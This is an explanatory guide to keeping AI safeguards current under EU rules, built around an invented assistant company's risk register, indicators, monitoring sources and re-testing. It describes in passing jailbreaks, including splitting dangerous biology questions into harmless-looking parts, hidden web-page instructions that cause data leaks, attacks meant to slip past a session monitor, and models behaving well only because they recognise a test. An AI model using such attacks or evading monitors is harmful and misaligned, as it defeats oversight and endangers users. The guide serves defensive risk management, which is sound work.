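# Keeping AI safety measures up to date as the technology advances

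## Why safety measures fall behind, and what "state of the art" requires

Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that lower a risk from the system. Common safeguards include training a model to decline dangerous requests, filtering what users send and what the model returns, and having staff review suspicious accounts. An organisation normally chooses and tests its safeguards before release, but the system then stays in service for months or years while the technology advances. A safeguard that was good enough at release can become too weak without changing. Keeping safety measures up to date means noticing when this happens, testing again and replacing what has fallen behind, usually with fewer staff and less money than would be ideal.

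The running example is an invented company that offers the public an assistant able to open web pages and run code. The company tracks three risks: the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon, help someone carry out a cyberattack, or leak customer data by following instructions hidden in a web page.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), like the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability, or likelihood, and its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A leak of a few hundred customer records might happen every year and do limited damage, whereas help with a biological weapon may never lead to an attack but could contribute to a great many deaths if it did. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all current safeguards working.

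A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses that system in its own service. The example company is the provider of the assistant, and it may also provide the underlying model or license it from someone else. A bank that puts the assistant on its help pages is a deployer. The roles matter for repairs because a deployer can switch off a tool or restrict its users but usually cannot retrain the model.

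### How a fixed safeguard becomes inadequate

Safety measures can fall behind when the system or its surroundings gain abilities. Suppose the company released its assistant without the code tool and relied on a filter that scans each answer for working attack code. Six months later it adds the tool. The model and the filter haven't changed, but a user can now have the assistant probe a server in twenty small steps that each look like routine administration. The filter misses this because no answer contains attack code. Or suppose the company connects the assistant to its customer database. A hidden instruction that used to expose one conversation can now expose thousands of records, so a leak is more severe even though the filter catches the same share of attacks.

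The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for providers of general-purpose AI models, takes this problem into account. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the part of the Code that applies only to the most advanced models, lists access to tools as a possible source of risk. A recital (an introductory clause that explains the purpose of the rules) adds that system architecture, surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs can affect how well safeguards work.

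Attack methods also improve. Before release, the company's testers spend two weeks trying to get weapons-related answers past the biology filter, and they fail. A year later, somebody posts a universal jailbreak online. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules, and a universal one works on most harmful requests in an area, so a person with no skill at attacking models can paste it in and ask question after question. The testers' result was correct, but it covered only the attacks they knew how to make. When evaluating a safeguard, providers that sign the Safety and Security chapter agree to consider whether it works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

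Finally, an acceptable safeguard can become unacceptable because a clearly better one becomes available, even if the danger has not grown. People often tolerate a residual risk because nobody knows how to remove it at a reasonable cost, and that justification no longer holds once someone does. The law can also make an older safeguard inadequate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and bans, among other things, systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent and that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to its twelfth recital, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and also demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Suppose the company's assistant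 also makes pictures, and its only protection is a list of forbidden words. The list may block as many requests as it did on release day, but once other providers routinely run classifiers that inspect the finished image, the company will struggle to argue that the list is adequate.

When the company retests its own system, it should in principle find new abilities and new attacks. Retesting won't reveal a better protection developed elsewhere, so the company learns of it only if somebody is following work outside the company.

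### Two official meanings of "state of the art"

How far a company must go to improve its protections depends on what "state of the art" means, and European officials have defined the phrase in two conflicting ways.

One definition of "state of the art" comes from the standardisation request, in which the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The standards must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the Commission explains as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time. It must be based on "consolidated findings" from research and experience and be accepted as good practice in the field. It does not necessarily include the latest research if that research is still experimental or technically immature.

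The other definition is in the glossary of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published on 10 July 2025. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk currently accept as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale.

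The request's "state of the art" is close to what the Code calls "best practice", though the first refers to accepted practice in technology generally and the second to practice among a small group of firms. A compliance officer who assumes "state of the art" means the same in both texts will therefore misjudge the required standard by a whole level.

The difference makes some sense because the texts have different readers. Standards serve many manufacturers, including small ones whose costs the Commission tells the standards bodies to consider, and where possible they need criteria that an outsider can check objectively. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. Firms of that kind have research departments.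 But if consensus among so few companies defined best practice, a weak filter that they all settled for would qualify. A standard that goes beyond their consensus guards against this.

A hard case arises when a research group posts a preprint (a paper that has not been through peer review) about a new filter against biology jailbreaks. In the group's own tests, the filter stops nearly every known attack and causes few false refusals (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). Nobody else has reproduced the result, and no provider uses the filter.

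Under the standardisation request, a company may try the filter but does not need it to match the state of the art. One preprint is not a consolidated finding, nobody has accepted the filter as good practice, and the Commission has said that experimental research need not count.

Under the Code, "nobody uses it yet" is no defence, because a measure that goes beyond best practice will often be one that most providers have not adopted. Whether a single preprint puts the filter at the forefront is a separate matter, and the glossary offers no way to decide it. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. They propose three criteria, which they ground in EU legal precedent:

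- Availability: providers can feasibly adopt the measure now. For the new filter this turns on whether the preprint gives enough detail to rebuild it, and on whether it runs fast enough for a public service.
- Proportionality: the measure strikes a good balance between effectiveness and burden. A few false refusals look like a fair price where the harm in question is a biological weapon. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation that helped to write the memo, notes that uncertain or elevated risks justify more demanding measures even at greater cost.
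- Verifiability: people other than providers can check the claim, for instance through peer review or independent reproduction.

The filter may well meet the criteria of availability and proportionality. It does not yet meet the criterion of verifiability, and a successful trial inside the company would not fully fix that, because the memo proposes that providers alone should not validate such claims. On this reading, the filter is a candidate for the state of the art, and one independent reproduction could change its status within weeks. The criteria are not binding, and the memo calls for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to judge such claims and keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures. Without such a ruling, each provider has to decide for itself. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter must be able to justify their choice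 of any best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure they rely on. That duty does not cover measures they considered and rejected, though a company that rejects a promising filter would be wise to record why.

Best practice and the state of the art describe how advanced a measure is, whereas the Code's third term, "appropriate", means suitable and necessary to achieve the intended assessment or reduction of systemic risk. A measure can meet this test through best practice, the state of the art, or something newer. On its own, this definition would let a provider argue that ordinary practice is enough. But according to the Code's first recital, a provider will in many cases have to match or exceed the state of the art for its measures to count as appropriate. The exception is where something less advanced can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

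"Conclusively" is a high bar. The data-leak risk illustrates this, although it is not one of the systemic risks that the Code specifies. Removing web access is a crude, old measure, but it completely prevents hidden instructions on web pages from reaching the assistant. Removing the code tool does not rule out cyberattacks in the same way, because the model can still write attack code for a user to run elsewhere. A filter that cuts successful jailbreaks from one in ten to one in a hundred does not rule them out either. In practice, the exception seems to favour measures that remove a capability, so a provider that wants to keep the capability will usually still need state-of-the-art measures.

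The Code is also stricter about testing than about safeguards. It expressly requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for evaluating models and for measuring how well safeguards withstand attack, while its main commitment on safety mitigations requires "appropriate" ones. A preprint describing a new way to break filters therefore affects a signatory more directly than one describing a new filter, because the signatory's tests must account for the attack if it is part of the state of the art.

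### Who must comply, and from what date

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and regulates models and systems separately. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). The drafting chairs, who had only a handful of providers in mind, warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years.

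The Code's Safety and Security chapter is one way to meet the systemic-risk duties. The duties are law, but following the Code is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance by other means. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, found the Code an adequate tool for this purpose on 1 August 2025. However, the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. By contrast, a high-risk system that follows a published harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

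The Act's risk-management duties apply to high-risk systems. Broadly, these are either systems for uses listed in an annex, such as biometric identification, or AI safety components in products that already need third-party safety approval. A general assistant for the public is probably not high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of those uses.

The example company's duties therefore depend largely on where its model comes from. If it trained one of the most advanced models itself, it has the systemic-risk duties and can sign the Safety and Security chapter, whose list of specified risks includes biological weapons and cyber offence. Data leaks are not on that list, but privacy is among the examples that signatories draw on when looking for further risks. If the company licenses its model, the supplier has the systemic-risk duties. The chapter places no commitments on the company,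 the high-risk rules probably don't apply, and both definitions of the state of the art serve mainly as voluntary standards. The ban on non-consensual sexual images would still apply, because it covers all kinds of AI systems.

| Rules | Who must comply | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | Model providers | Since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
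| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Voluntary; published 10 July 2025 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers of any AI system | From 2 December 2026 |
| Risk management, high-risk systems for listed uses | Mainly system providers | From 2 December 2027 |
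| Risk management, high-risk systems in regulated products | Mainly system providers | From 2 August 2028 |

The dates for general-purpose models come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the start of enforcement. The other legal dates come from the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties from their general start date of 2 August 2026.

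Late standards were a major cause of that delay. The European Commission had asked for them by 31 August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The Commission's *General FAQ* still describes the standards for high-risk systems as in development, so providers have a definition of the state of the art but do not yet have finished standards for applying it.

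The July 2025 text of the Code still appears to be current. Its chairs had asked for regular updates, for example every two years, but no revised version had appeared by early August 2026. On 17 July 2026, signatories and the AI Office were discussing how to implement the existing measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The Omnibus changed the Code's legal footing that month by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal implementing act and requiring it to publish its assessment of whether they are adequate.

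Under a transitional rule in the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before its start date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. A private provider that leaves an old system unchanged can therefore keep selling it without meeting the risk-management requirements, however outdated its safeguards become, while a provider that redesigns the system to make it safer may become subject to the full set of duties. The amended article does not list which changes count as significant, so a provider planning to replace a major safeguard will need legal advice first.

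## Deciding what to watch and sorting what is found

The example company can't follow everything published about AI, and most of it has no bearing on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. A team that starts from the news will spend its week on whatever attracted the most attention, so it is better to start from the safeguards and work out what changes would make each one too weak. The company can keep the answers in a register of assumptions, a list of what must stay true for each safeguard to be adequate.

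### Writing the register

Each entry lists the claim that a risk is acceptable, the evidence for that claim, the assumption behind the evidence, an indicator the company can measure, a limit on that indicator, an owner responsible for the entry, and a review date. The table has one entry for each of the company's three risks, with invented figures. The company has now added a monitor, a program that looks for signs of attack across a whole session, because its old filter checked answers one at a time.

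| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant gives a novice no meaningful help in making a weapon | Attacks run through the assistant rarely both succeed and escape the monitor | Hidden instructions rarely cause a leak, and a leak exposes one conversation at most |
| Evidence | Six skilled testers spent 80 hours each on 50 test requests and got no useful answer | The assistant completed 10 of 50 practice break-ins; the monitor stopped 92% of staged attack sessions | 3 of 1,000 test pages with hidden instructions caused a leak |
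| What must stay true | Nobody has a way past the filter that a novice could copy | The assistant is no more capable than it was in the tests, and attackers haven't learned to fool the monitor | The assistant can't read the customer database, and the test pages resemble current attacks |
| Indicator | Tester hours before the first useful answer; universal jailbreaks that work on the assistant | Share of practice break-ins completed; share of staged sessions stopped | Share of test pages that cause a leak; number of data stores the assistant can read |
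| Limit | Under 80 hours, or one working universal jailbreak | More than 2% of attacks succeed and escape the monitor | More than 1% of pages, or any new data store |
| Owner | Head of biosecurity | Head of security | Head of privacy |
| Next review | 1 December 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 1 November 2026 |

The data-leak entry shows why the assumption should have its own line. If the product team connects the assistant to the customer database, the claim becomes false that day, even though the test result is still three pages in a thousand. No outside source would report the change, and the head of privacy would hear about it only if the product team has to check the register before connecting anything.

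Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to do part of this work anyway. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider's report on its model must justify why the systemic risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider has to update the report if one of those conditions comes true. It may also have to do so when the model gains tools or computing power, when a similar model is involved in a serious incident, or when new research undermines the tests that the provider relied on. A provider could satisfy the wording with a condition like "significant advances in jailbreaking", but nobody could tell when that had happened, whereas they could tell when an indicator had passed a set limit.

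The register is similar to a safety case, but smaller. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. In those industries, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the justification changes little between the system's validation and the next design change or certification cycle. AI systems lack that stability because people discover many of their abilities only after training.

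In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which an organisation updates as the system and the evidence change. Lee and colleagues build on that idea by tying safety claims to live measurements. They also point out that a supplier may update a model without notice. When a company licenses a model, the company's test results hold only for the version it tested, so the version needs its own entry. The indicator can be the supplier's version number or, if the supplier doesn't give one, a fixed set of prompts whose answers the company compares every day.

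Most entries rest on more assumptions than their authors first write down. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through what has to hold before a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, can support a claim about the deployed system. Their list includes the following:

- The test requests resemble the ones that real misusers would make.
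- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in service.
- The testers are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for, and they have the resources and the incentive to try hard.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in service, and isn't merely behaving well because it has recognised a test.
- The developer can bring a rising risk back down within a set period. Clymer and colleagues use one month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in.

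The company's biology entry doesn't explicitly cover any of these. A fuller register would list each separately, because they fail for different reasons. For instance, if somebody starts selling a program that finds jailbreaks automatically, a novice who buys it may outperform the company's testers, even though the filter and the published jailbreaks haven't changed.

It also helps to have outsiders look for assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that such harm requires both top human-level stealth and some awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of them.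 The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had needed no stealth, and found the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. In both cases, privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls were enough. Better tests of the model's stealth would not have fixed the argument, because its weak point was the assumption that harm requires stealth.

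The same reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, and they had to supply their own definition of severe harm. A register claim should therefore name the model version, the tools and the users it covers. The reviewers also wanted the safety case to state and justify how long it would remain valid, because an AI developer works to build many of the abilities that would undermine it. The company is in the same position when it improves its code tool, so its own product plans should come before any outside source on the watch list.

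### Choosing indicators and limits

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting indicators in pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator is one for how well the safeguards work. The developer links the two with an if-then rule, under which the control indicator must reach a set level of its own once the risk indicator reaches a certain level. In the paper's fictional example, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the developer must have security at level 3 of a published scale to keep the yearly risk of around $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the accepted risk, the level of danger and the level of control determines the third.

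The company's cyber entry works this way. The assistant completes 20% of the practice break-ins, and the monitor lets 8% of attack sessions through. If the monitor misses strong and weak attacks equally often, then 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6% of attacks both succeed and escape, which is under the 2% limit. Now suppose that a better code tool lifts the completion rate to 40%. The monitor is as good as ever, but the combined figure has doubled to 3.2%. The stop rate that the company needs is

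required stop rate = 1 − (limit ÷ completion rate),

which comes to 90% at the original completion rate, 95% at a completion rate of 40%, and 97.5% at 80%. Somebody who watched only the monitor would see a steady 92% and conclude that all was well.

The assumption that the monitor misses all attacks equally often is probably too optimistic. The attacks most likely to succeed may also look the most like routine administration, in which case the true figure is higher than the product. The company can check by running complete break-ins with the monitor switched on and counting how many get through.

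Published company policies contain few indicators of this sort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk. None set a measurable limit for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the companies' own models, such as what attackers can do or how cheaply people can increase a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

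These scores measure only what companies have promised in public, and a company may do more in private. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, and they scored companies against that framework, so low marks partly reflect a disagreement about what such policies should contain. But the absence of any numerical limit on safeguards doesn't depend on the scoring.

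Limits also need reasons. For misuse, Clymer and colleagues compare the time it takes to get past the safeguards with the time the answers would save. Suppose an assistant without safeguards would save a novice 400 hours of work. If getting past the safeguards takes 500 hours, the novice loses 100 hours by using the assistant. If a new attack cuts that time to 50 hours, the novice saves 350. In their full model, they also estimate how long novices are willing to persist, and use this to convert the hours into an estimate of risk.

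By this reasoning, the company's biology entry looks weak. Its testers each failed for 80 hours, which shows that a skilled person needs more than 80 hours to get through, but not that they need more than 400. This gap came to light because the company wrote down a limit and a reason for it. Clymer and colleagues extrapolate from the rate at which testers make progress, but these testers made none, so there is no trend to extend. The company would have to test for longer, or measure separately how much time account bans add.

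A limit must also allow for lead time, which is the time between deciding to change a safeguard and having the change working in the deployed system. If the indicator is falling by ten tester hours a month and a new filter takes three months to install, the company has to start when the indicator is still 30 hours above the unacceptable level.

That calculation works only for gradual decline, and a universal jailbreak can appear suddenly. Clymer and colleagues address this by requiring that, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk over the following month would stay below the threshold. Their argument holds if harm builds up slowly compared with the time repairs take. But a repair can't retrieve answers someone has already saved, so for biology the company has good reason to prepare something faster than a new filter, such as temporarily restricting biology questions to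 users whose identity it has checked.

Some risks have no usable indicator yet. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. The register entry for such a risk can give a named expert's written judgement instead of a number, and an earlier review date.

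### Where news of advances comes from

The Code has two lists of ways to gather information. The first, for information that doesn't depend on the provider's own model, includes web searches, literature reviews, analyses of what competing models can do, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts. The second, for monitoring after release, includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report faults), public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media. For serious incidents, the Code adds police and media reports. These are all examples, and the provider decides how widely and deeply to search according to the risk.

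The lists don't cover how quickly each source provides information or what it leaves out. The table below gives rough judgements of both, based on how each source is produced. As the company builds up its own records, it should use those instead.

| Source | What it catches | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers and preprints | New attacks, filters and test methods | Weeks to months after the discovery | Attacks that nobody publishes |
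| Evaluators' reports | Weaknesses that outsiders find with good access to a model | Weeks to months after testing | Models they didn't test; details they withhold for security |
| Public trackers | Broad gains in ability across many models | Days to weeks after a release | The company's own tools and safeguards |
| Incident databases | Harm that has already happened elsewhere | Weeks or more after the harm | Near misses; incidents that firms keep quiet |
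| User reports | Odd behaviour in everyday use | Hours to days | Faults that users can't see or that they benefit from |
| Bug bounties | Working attacks on the company's own system | Sometimes before the attack spreads | Finders who can earn more elsewhere |
| Forums and social media | Jailbreaks that novices already copy | Days | Private groups; much of the rest is noise |
| Other providers' system cards (documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards) | Abilities that the company's next model may have; safeguards that others use | Release day, which can be months after the first internal finding | Results that the provider chose to leave out |
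| Sharing between companies | Attack details too dangerous to publish | Hours to weeks | Firms outside the arrangement |

Some of the delay comes from rules. Under the Code, signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safety measures. A signatory normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. This limit protects the evaluators, but a rival with the same weakness may still wait about six weeks to read about it. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but the Code doesn't require them to tell competitors.

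Private sharing can close part of this gap. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave details of vulnerabilities out of public documents to reduce misuse, especially if they share those details with auditors or security information-sharing organisations. A company that reads only public material will miss these details, so it has a reason to join such an organisation.

The right mix of sources differs by risk. Incident databases suit data leaks, which happen often enough to leave a record. They are nearly useless for biological weapons, because the first entry could be the catastrophe that the company wanted to prevent. For biology, the early signs are more likely to appear in bounty reports and on forums. In the bounty programme that Clymer and colleagues describe, the company also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice, defined as someone with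 less than $30,000 available, might conceivably spend. The company can then treat a falling price as a warning even before it has seen the attack.

User reports are weak evidence about hidden instructions, because a user whose data leaks usually sees nothing unusual. The head of privacy should rely on bounties and test pages updated with each new published attack.

Somebody has to do the reading, and organisations can easily leave this to chance. In July 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the EU's AI Office had this problem. They said its staff were exceptional but few and always facing urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development" and consider what it meant for the Office's work. The chairs wanted a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on the most advanced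 systems. The need has grown since, because the Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. That year Eder and colleagues were still proposing that the Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, which suggests that it had none when they wrote. It may, however, have assigned people to scan without publishing a register. The company can avoid this problem by giving one person the task and making sure product deadlines don't take up the time set aside for it.

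### Sorting five hundred items a week

Suppose these sources bring in 500 items a week, of which five matter. At ten minutes each, reading them all takes 83 hours, more than two people's working week. The company therefore puts every item through four questions, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does it touch an assumption in the register?
2. Is it credible?
3. Does it reproduce on the company's own system?
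4. How severe is the consequence?

A language model with a copy of the register can cheaply make a first pass at question 1. Suppose this filter catches 90% of the items that matter and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. It passes 4.5 of the five important items and 49.5 of the other 495, which leaves 54 to read, or about nine hours' work. Only one in twelve of those matters, so readers have to resist skimming. The filter also misses an important item every two weeks, on average.

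Medical researchers have tested language models on a similar task. A systematic review collects all the studies on a clinical question, which requires screening thousands of titles and abstracts. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* compared four models from 2024 with conventional human screening on five clinical questions. The table applies its results to the company's 500 items. Sensitivity is the share of relevant items that the filter catches, and specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it rejects.

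| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Items left to read each week | Important items missed each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 90% | 90% | 54 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 97% | 19 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 93% | 39 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 79 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 104 | 0.3 |

The assumed filter is therefore realistic for models of that generation, but the estimates are imprecise. The interval around GPT-4o's sensitivity is 67% to 94%, so the company's filter would miss anywhere from one relevant item every three weeks to more than three every two weeks. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports similar results. Across five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the relevant studies, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. Relevant studies made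 up about 0.5% to 14% of the material, a range that includes the company's 1%.

The instructions given to the model also matter. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* describes how researchers wrote 515 prompts and tested them on open models. On average, the models caught 83.6% of the relevant papers but rejected only 36.6% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, the company would still have about 318 items a week to read. The prompts with the best F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, reduced the reading but caught only 72.2% of the relevant papers. At that rate, the company would miss 1.4 important items a week.

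So a balanced score is the wrong target here. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* makes the same point about medicine, where leaving out a relevant study is generally worse than including an irrelevant one. For the company, a false alarm wastes ten minutes, while a miss could leave a working biology jailbreak unnoticed for weeks. It should be willing to read 80 or 100 items a week if that means fewer misses.

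Newer models probably do better. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* found that mid-2025 models could screen large batches at once without losing much accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at avoiding misses, and GPT-5 at avoiding false alarms. The paper suggests that combining models might offset the quirks of each. With two filters of the assumed quality whose errors are independent, the company would read every item that either one passes, which comes to 99 a week, and miss one important item every 20 weeks. In practice, two models will often misjudge the same oddly worded item, so the real gain is smaller.

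None of this measures the company's actual task, which is harder in one respect. A medical reviewer knows in advance what kind of study counts, but the company does not. For example, a paper about instructions hidden in calendar invitations may never mention web pages, yet the same trick might defeat the company's web safeguard. The company therefore has to test its own filter. Spot-checking rejected items is a slow way to do this. The filter rejects about 446 items a week, of which an average of half an item matters, so somebody who rereads 45 of them each week will find a miss about once every 20 weeks. It is quicker to mix in past items that turned out to matter and count how many the filter catches. Even then, if it catches 45 out of 50, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

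The filter also creates a security risk because it reads forum posts and web pages by strangers, some of them attackers. A post could contain a hidden instruction to mark it as irrelevant, the same kind of attack behind the company's own data-leak risk. The filter should have no tools and no access to customer data, and any item that appears to contain instructions for a machine should go straight to a person.

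Question 2, on credibility, takes a specialist a few minutes. They check whether the source describes a method, names the models and safeguards it attacked, and has a record of being right, and whether anyone else has repeated the result. A single unreviewed preprint with a clear method is enough reason to try an attack, because an attacker only needs to succeed once. A new protection has to work against many attacks, so the company can wait for independent confirmation before relying on it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) marks the measures in its catalogue that are still experimental, which helps when assessing new protections.

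To answer question 3, the company tries to reproduce the finding on its own assistant. If it succeeds, the question is settled, but a failure is weaker evidence because the source may have left out a detail or the attack may need adapting to the company's filter. The company uses the fourth answer, on severity, to decide how fast it has to act and who must approve the response.

Three items from one week show how the questions are applied. A preprint reports that several commercial assistants answer dangerous biology questions when the user splits them into harmless-looking parts. The preprint is relevant to the biology entry and describes its method, so the testers try it and get six useful answers within an afternoon. An afternoon is far below the 80-hour limit, and the possible harm is catastrophic, so the head of biosecurity is told the same day.

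A forum user boasts that they can steal customer lists from "any AI browser", and posts a screenshot but no method. The claim relates to the data-leak entry and isn't very credible, but checking it takes little work. The security team builds ten test pages from what the screenshot shows. None of them works, so the team adds them to the regular test set and closes the item.

The third item is a rival's system card, which reports that a model did much better on practice break-ins when given more running time. The company's assistant hasn't changed, but its entry depends on the assistant being no more capable than it was in the tests, and users can already let it run for longer than the testers did. The team repeats the tests with more running time, and the assistant completes 20 of the 50 break-ins. The monitor now needs to stop 95% of attack sessions but stops 92%, so the company has crossed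 a limit.

For the most serious risks, severity should also influence the earlier questions. A report of a biology jailbreak is worth a day of testing even if it has only a one-in-twenty chance of being real, whereas a report of a minor leak with the same odds can wait until somebody adds detail.

Question 1 is the weak spot of the procedure, because the register contains only dangers that somebody has already thought of. In an example from Campos and colleagues, assessments of biological risk had looked at what a model learned in training. Then models became able to take in very long documents, and they could draw dangerous knowledge from material the user supplied. A register built around training data would have had no entry for that. The companies' own policies are no help here, since all twelve in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds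 of risk.

The filter therefore needs a second instruction, to pass on items that relate to no existing entry but describe a new kind of harm or a new way for a safeguard to fail. Once a month, the owners can review these items and decide which need an entry. They can use the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues as a checklist of known sources of risk, though its compilers warn that it isn't exhaustive. Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a list of categories.

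The owners should write down the reason for each decision, as Barrett and colleagues recommend for choices between safeguards. An item that looked like nonsense in March may turn up again in June with a method, and readers can use a one-line note to see what was missing the first time.

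## Re-testing what the deployed system can do

The example company's assistant went from completing 10 practice break-ins to 20, with no change to the model, because the testers let it run longer. If the company had tested only before releases, it would still be relying on the lower figure, so it needs to re-test deployed systems on a schedule.

### How a released system gains abilities

A system can become more capable after release in at least five ways:

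- Added tools, such as the code tool that the company gave its assistant after release.
- Better surrounding software, often called scaffolding. This is the program that splits a job into steps, keeps notes and sends the model back to fix its mistakes.
- More computing per answer. The assistant can work for longer, or produce a hundred answers and keep the best one.
- Further training. The provider, or a customer with permission to adapt the model, trains it on examples from one field.
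- New uses. A laboratory that connects the assistant to its equipment lets it carry out chemistry that it could previously only describe.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of how large such gains are. They measured each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which the original training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

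One example is a program that picks the best of many answers to a maths problem. Training the underlying model with roughly 200 times more computing raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. Training the picking program on human checks of each step of reasoning raised it by 8 points. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of computing, that 8-point gain is equivalent to training the underlying model with about 8 times more computing (200^(8/20)).

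| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser for factual questions | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Agent software that gives subtasks to copies of the model | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
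| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

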